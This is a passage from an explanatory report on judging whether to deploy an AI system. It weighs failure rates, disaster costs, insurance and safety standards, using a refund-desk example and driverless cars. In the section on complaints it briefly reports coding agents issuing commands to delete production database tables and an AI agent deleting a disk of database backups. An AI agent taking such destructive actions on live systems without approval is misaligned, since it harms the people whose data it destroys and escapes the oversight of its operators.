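In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations can miss violations, because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

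### How to investigate a report

Suppose the viral post is about a refusal like the one for the cracked kettle, where the AI missed the customer's photo. The retailer can investigate in five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure. Staff run the same request 20 times through the version that handled it, with payments switched off. The AI refuses every time.
2. Find the cause. They change one thing at a time. When they save the photo in a different format, the AI approves the refund. It turns out that the software drops photos in one phone maker's format before the AI sees them.
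3. Search the logs for similar cases. Last month the AI refused 300 requests that came with photos in that format.
4. Estimate the rate. Staff check 60 of the 300 at random and find that 24 refusals (40%) were wrong. That implies about 120 wrong refusals a month, with a 95% range of roughly 85 to 160.
5. Fix the fault, restrict the system or accept the risk.

A customer may be right about a fault that staff can't reproduce. If the fault appears in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 36% chance of not showing it, and staff would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They also need the customer's exact version and settings, since Anthropic's staff missed the clearing bug partly because of internal experiments.

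The search should target the cause, because most affected customers never complained. Searching for angry messages about kettles would miss a customer who politely sent a photo of a torn coat.

Here the retailer should fix the software and review the 300 refusals. Until the fix is ready, it can send new refusals with such photos to staff, who would spend about 25 hours a month on them at five minutes each. The retailer could reasonably accept the risk if the fault affected only one small refund a year and cost thousands of dollars to correct. If the fix works, the AI's failure rate falls from 2% to about 1.76%. The person who posted the complaint was right about the fault, but the AI was making fewer mistakes than the staff even before the fix.

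After a severe failure, the retailer should restrict the system first. If the AI has emailed someone's bank details to a stranger, staff should stop it from sending emails and then try to reproduce the leak. After any fix, they should keep checking for the same failure, since it may have another cause, as it did at Waymo.

### Complaints that come to nothing

These cases became well known because the problems were real. Companies seldom publish an account of a complaint that proved baseless, so nobody can use the published cases to work out how often complaints are right, or to conclude that companies should always trust complaints and testers' doubts.

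OpenAI's account, for example, doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. The chance that an update they object to is faulty is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%

That would justify a few days of extra testing, but probably not cancelling the update.

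*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) includes a rare account of a false alarm. Two coding agents sent dangerous-looking commands to delete tables from production databases. A review found that the developers had recently created the tables as temporary workspace and planned to rebuild them. The agents had permission, and the company lost no production data. But the review also found that the agents could make destructive changes to live systems without anyone approving each command, so a different task could have caused damage.

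Other reports never get an explanation. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another thread on Railway's forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo says an AI agent deleted a disk containing backups of a production database. The customer later marked the thread as solved, but nobody had replied, so readers can't tell what went wrong or whether the data was recovered.

The refund desk can improve its records by writing down the result of every investigation, including those that find nothing. If staff investigate 60 reports in a year, spend three hours on each and find 12 real faults, the records will show that they find one fault for every 15 hours of work. The records may also show that complaints with an order number and a screenshot turn out to involve a real fault far more often than general complaints that the AI has got worse, in which case staff would know which reports to open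 first.

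## Weighing benefits against failures

By now the refund desk's manager can estimate how often the AI fails and how severe its failures are. To decide whether to keep it, the manager can combine those estimates with the cost of running the desk:

expected cost per case = handling cost + the sum, over every kind of failure, of probability × cost

Staff time costs $5 a case, and staff get 4% of decisions wrong. A wrong decision costs the customer and the retailer a combined $40 on average. Using staff therefore costs $5 + 0.04 × $40 = $6.60 a case. The AI costs $0.50 a case to run and gets 2% of decisions wrong, so using it costs $0.50 + 0.02 × $40 = $1.30 a case.

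That leaves out rare disasters, such as a leak of the whole customer file or an organised fraud that the AI pays out on. If each disaster costs $200,000, the answer depends on how often they happen:

| Disasters | Their cost per case | AI's total per case | Compared with staff, per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $1.30 | Saves $265,000 |
| One per 100,000 cases | $2.00 | $3.30 | Saves $165,000 |
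| One per 37,700 cases | $5.30 | $6.60 | Breaks even |
| One per 20,000 cases | $10.00 | $11.30 | Costs $235,000 more |

By the rule of three, the retailer needs about 113,000 cases without a disaster to rule out a disaster rate above break-even. Collecting them would take over two months at full volume, or almost two years with 10% of customers. A single disaster along the way would raise the requirement to about 179,000 cases.

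The comparison favors the staff because it assumes they never cause a disaster, but people also email files to the wrong address and fall for frauds. If staff caused one disaster per 200,000 cases, their cost would rise to $7.60, and the AI would break even at one disaster per 31,700 cases. The retailer can probably estimate the staff's rate better than the AI's, since it has years of records of their work at 600,000 requests a year.

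The cost of handling requests with the AI should include the cost of monitoring it. Auditing 400 cases a week at $5 each adds about $0.17 to every request, which isn't enough to change the decision here.

### Changing the system before rejecting it

Even at one disaster per 20,000 cases, the manager has options besides dropping the AI, such as capping the damage. If the AI can open only one customer's record at a time, and the payment software freezes after an unusual run of refunds, a disaster might cost at most $20,000. The AI's total then falls from $11.30 to $2.30. The break-even rate becomes one disaster per 3,800 cases, and the retailer can rule out a higher rate in about a week at full volume. Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting databases limits damage in much the same way.

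Another option is to have staff approve large refunds. Suppose large refunds make up 5% of requests and four in five disasters are frauds involving them. Approval adds $0.25 to the average cost per case. If reviewers stop 80% of these frauds, the AI's average total cost per case is $5.15, which is cheaper than using the staff, but if they stop only 30%, it is $9.15, which is more expensive. The manager should therefore test the reviewers with planted frauds before relying on them.

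A smaller rollout limits the total cost, though the cost per case stays the same. If it serves 10% of customers, the AI with frequent disasters costs $23,500 a month more than staff would, instead of $235,000. The smaller rollout also gives the manager time to find out which kind of AI this is.

### What a longer trial is worth

Suppose the manager thinks that one disaster per 100,000 cases and one per 20,000 are equally likely. Disasters then cost an average of $6 a case and the AI costs $7.30, so a manager who had to make a permanent decision would keep the staff.

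A trial can do better than that. If the AI handles 10% of requests for four months, or 20,000 cases, it costs an expected $14,000 more than the staff would. There is a 59% chance of no disaster during the trial. In that case, the probability of the higher disaster rate falls from 50% to 31%, and the AI's expected cost falls to $5.78 per case. Releasing it to everyone would then save an expected $41,000 a month. If a disaster happens, the manager gives the work back to the staff. The expected saving from running the trial is therefore about 59% × $41,000, or $24,000, for each month after it ends.

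The $14,000 is only an average, and the retailer has a 41% chance of at least one $200,000 disaster during the trial. It should first learn what it can from cheaper tests, either by doing a shadow run or by paying people to attack a sealed-off copy of the system. The information from a trial is also worthless if no result would change the manager's mind.

### Losses without a usable average

The rule needs an average cost for a disaster, and some kinds of loss don't have one that anybody can estimate. Suppose every disaster costs at least $50,000, and the chance that one costs more than *x* dollars is (50,000/*x*)^α. The smaller α is, the more common huge losses are. At one disaster per 100,000 cases, the results are:

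| α | Disasters costing over $500,000 | Average cost | AI's total per case | Average cost if nothing can exceed $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 | 5% | $200,000 | $3.30 | $145,000 |
| 1.1 | 8% | $550,000 | $6.80 | $179,000 |
| 1 | 10% | Infinite | Infinite | $200,000 |

The retailer would need hundreds of disasters to tell 5% from 8%, yet that difference determines whether the AI outperforms the staff. Pooling the risk with other companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that when one loss can dwarf all the others, each new policy can add more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

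The best response is to cap the loss, as in the last column. With a $1 million cap, the average hardly depends on α, so the manager can use the rule again. The cap has to limit the harm itself, for example by restricting what data the AI can reach. Bankruptcy would also cap the retailer's loss, but its customers would bear the rest. If no cap is possible, the manager should ask whether the retailer could survive the worst plausible case before looking at averages.

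### Harms that are hard to price

A leaked address could lead a violent former partner to a customer's door, and many people would refuse to put a dollar figure on that. The manager can often avoid doing so by calculating the break-even cost instead. At one disaster per 100,000 cases, the AI is a better choice than the staff as long as a disaster costs less than $530,000. The manager then only has to judge whether the harm is worse than that, which is easier than pricing it exactly. For a harm that no saving could justify, a fixed limit is better than a price. For example, the retailer could give the AI no access to addresses.

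People may also object to the kind of risk, not just its size. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that society tends to overvalue the risk of death from a nuclear meltdown and undervalue deaths on the road, and may reject a net gain in safety that brings a particularly frightening risk. A retailer might reasonably accept some additional ordinary failures to avoid one that terrifies its customers, but it should work out how many.

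### Gains and losses that fall on different people

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* also describes an argument that reducing road deaths could still be wrong if it makes one group safer by putting another in more danger. Suppose driverless cars cut deaths among people in cars from 80 to 40 but raise deaths among cyclists from 20 to 30. The total falls from 100 to 70, but cyclists could fairly complain that they were put in more danger to make other people safer.

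The same thing can happen at the refund desk. In the earlier example, the AI gets 10% of Spanish requests wrong. If staff get 4% of them wrong, as they do overall, the AI makes two and a half times as many wrong decisions for Spanish-speaking customers. Yet at one disaster per 100,000 cases, the AI costs $6.50 per Spanish request and staff cost $6.60, so the rule narrowly favours the AI.

The answer is to look at each group separately and refuse to make any of them much worse off than before. Here, sending the 2,500 Spanish requests to staff costs only about $250 more a month and prevents 150 wrong decisions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly says that a safety target should consider whether pedestrians and other vulnerable road users face more risk.

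Job losses are harder to weigh, because the rule counts the staff time that the AI saves as a gain, even though some of that saving is wages that workers lose. UC San Diego reports that lower-income and rural people were less inclined to adopt driverless cars and strongly concerned about economic harm. A company can spend part of its savings on retraining or severance pay, but unless it does, the gain to shareholders doesn't compensate the workers who lose wages.

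### One fault at many companies

Each retailer's calculation also leaves out the risk that many retailers fail at the same time. If 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance a year of a $200,000 disaster, and the disasters are independent, there will usually be between 4 and 16 a year, costing about $2 million on average. If all the retailers use the same model and a fault hits them together, there may be none for decades and then 1,000 at once, costing $200 million. The yearly average is the same, but an insurer that had saved for 16 disasters couldn't pay for 1,000.

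Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. They also describe a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. So far, though, most such flaws have come to light through security researchers, not large losses. They add that most developers keep a backup from another provider. That should help when a model goes offline, but probably less when it keeps running but gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

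The rule still holds for a single retailer when other retailers share the fault, because sharing it doesn't change that retailer's expected cost. But the retailer should keep enough trained staff to run the desk for a while, because outside help will be scarce if every other retailer needs it in the same week. Regulators and insurers have to deal with the combined risk, since no single company has much reason to.

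### How insurers deal with thin data

Insurers face the manager's problem with money at stake, and they have very few past losses to learn from. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, propose this formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The system factor reflects safeguards, the sector factor reflects how risky the industry is, and the accumulation loading is an extra charge for faults that affect many customers at once. An insurer can estimate severity from the cost of similar human mistakes and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible. It can estimate probability from tests that imitate the customer's real work. Exposure should ideally be a direct measure of how much the customer uses the AI.

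For the refund desk, severity × probability × exposure is $200,000 × 1/100,000 × 600,000 requests, or $1.2 million a year. With a 20% loading for accumulation, a 20% profit margin and the other factors at 1, the premium is $1.8 million, or $3 a request. This raises the AI's total from $3.30 to $4.30, still below the staff's cost. But the retailer would pay $600,000 a year more than it expects to lose. It can budget for a $200,000 loss every two months, so it would make more sense to insure only against losses large enough to threaten the business.

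Relying on tests instead of loss records is risky, since even OpenAI's replays of real conversations sometimes gave estimates far from the live rate. But tests at least measure the current system, whereas loss records describe systems that companies may have already replaced. Insurers have also managed with little data before. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers were estimating accident risks accurately by the 1970s, and credit this partly to extensive inspections.

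The evidence on AI losses so far is mixed. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over that period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst losses are getting larger, since wrongful death suits have now come after earlier cases like Air Canada's. In the decision rule, probability may be falling while severity rises, so their product could rise or fall.

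Insurance claims data are inconclusive. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, on "very limited claim activity to date". *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. But *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. That growth started from almost nothing, and the total for 2020 to 2025 was only slightly over 700 lawsuits.

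Many insurers are responding by refusing to cover the risk. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

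*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that more insurers were applying to use the clauses, but that nobody yet knew how widely they would use them. By August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Doyle argues that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". When AI has some part in most of a company's work, lawyers can argue about whether almost any loss arose from it.

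Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 26 products and exclusions treat 55 kinds of AI threat. Where an insurer had taken a public position on a threat, it claimed to cover it in just over half of cases, was unclear in about a quarter and excluded it in a fifth. These figures come largely from marketing material, so the contracts probably cover less.

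Leung and colleagues judge each risk by six criteria, including whether losses are independent, whether they have an upper limit and whether the premium is affordable. False statements by a chatbot meet all six. The failure of a model that many companies share does not meet the three listed here, and no product in the study covers such losses across many insurers. Insurers will cover AI mistakes that are limited and separate, but they cap or exclude those that could be enormous or simultaneous. This supports two of the objections to the simple cost rule.

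The refund desk's manager should ask which insurance policy would pay for each kind of failure before relying on any of them. Wrong refunds are financial losses, which general liability policies don't usually cover. A leak of customers' details might fall under a cyber policy that doesn't mention AI, so the retailer should find out how its insurer reads the wording before a leak happens.

### Whether AI should match people or beat them

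The cost rule can favour an AI that makes more mistakes than people do if it is cheap enough, as with the Spanish requests. For driverless cars, regulators usually set a standard for safety itself, and people have long disagreed about how high it should be.

According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, a common standard is that a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human-driven one, usually measured by deaths. Stricter alternatives compare it only with unimpaired drivers, or require that it never be at fault in a crash. The UK's benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". German rules are less consistent. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that several paragraphs require hazard-free operation, while an annex calls for evidence that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles.

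The main argument for a modest standard is that waiting does harm. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They found that the earlier release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. At the refund desk, if the retailer waits six months for a version with a 1% failure rate, staff will make 6,000 more wrong decisions in that time than the current AI would. The retailer could instead install the current version now and upgrade in six months. Waiting helps only if early use makes the later version worse, slower to arrive or harder to introduce.

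Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, worry that early crashes could make people reluctant to use driverless cars. That reluctance could be hard to overcome, and so delay the cars that would save the most lives. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

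A higher standard also protects people who are already careful. Someone who crashes half as often as average and switches to a car that is 10% safer than average raises their risk by 80%. Deaths are also too rare to confirm a small improvement easily, so a car that seems 10% safer could easily be more dangerous. In January, Zipper (2026) doubted in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that anyone had shown driverless cars to be safer. The evidence since then makes that doubt hard to sustain for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but the doubt remains reasonable for deaths and for companies that publish no mileage.

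The public wants driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, not just as safe. In a survey of 1,745 Americans by Shariff and colleagues, only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants about this bias. Those participants lowered their opinion of their own driving and accepted less safe human drivers, but they demanded about as much safety from driverless cars as before. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79%.

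British respondents were somewhat easier to please. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a survey of 1,000 people in December 2024:

| Compared with a competent and careful driver, the car is | Would use it |
| --- | --- |
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The same people guessed on average that about 11,400 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. Someone who underestimates how dangerous human drivers are will see less need for an alternative. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) points out that researchers also tend to overlook this danger, since most studies measure how risky people find the machines and few measure how risky they find other drivers.

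These answers are about imaginary cars, and real passengers may behave differently. They also measure whether people would choose to ride, which is a poor guide to what the law should allow. Someone who refuses to ride in a driverless car can still be safer because one has replaced a drunk driver on the same road. Customers seeking refunds usually can't choose whether to deal with an AI system, which is a reason to give them an easy way to reach a person.

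A system should probably have to beat the baseline even on a cautious estimate, without making any group much worse off. The refund AI passes the first test, because the audit of 1,000 cases put its failure rate at 3.1% at most, and staff get 4% wrong. The AI would fail if the board instead required proof that it makes no more than half as many mistakes as staff. Its true rate is exactly 2%, so a typical audit's range would extend above 2% however many cases staff checked. While the retailer waited for proof, customers would get 1,000 more wrong decisions every month than they would with the AI.
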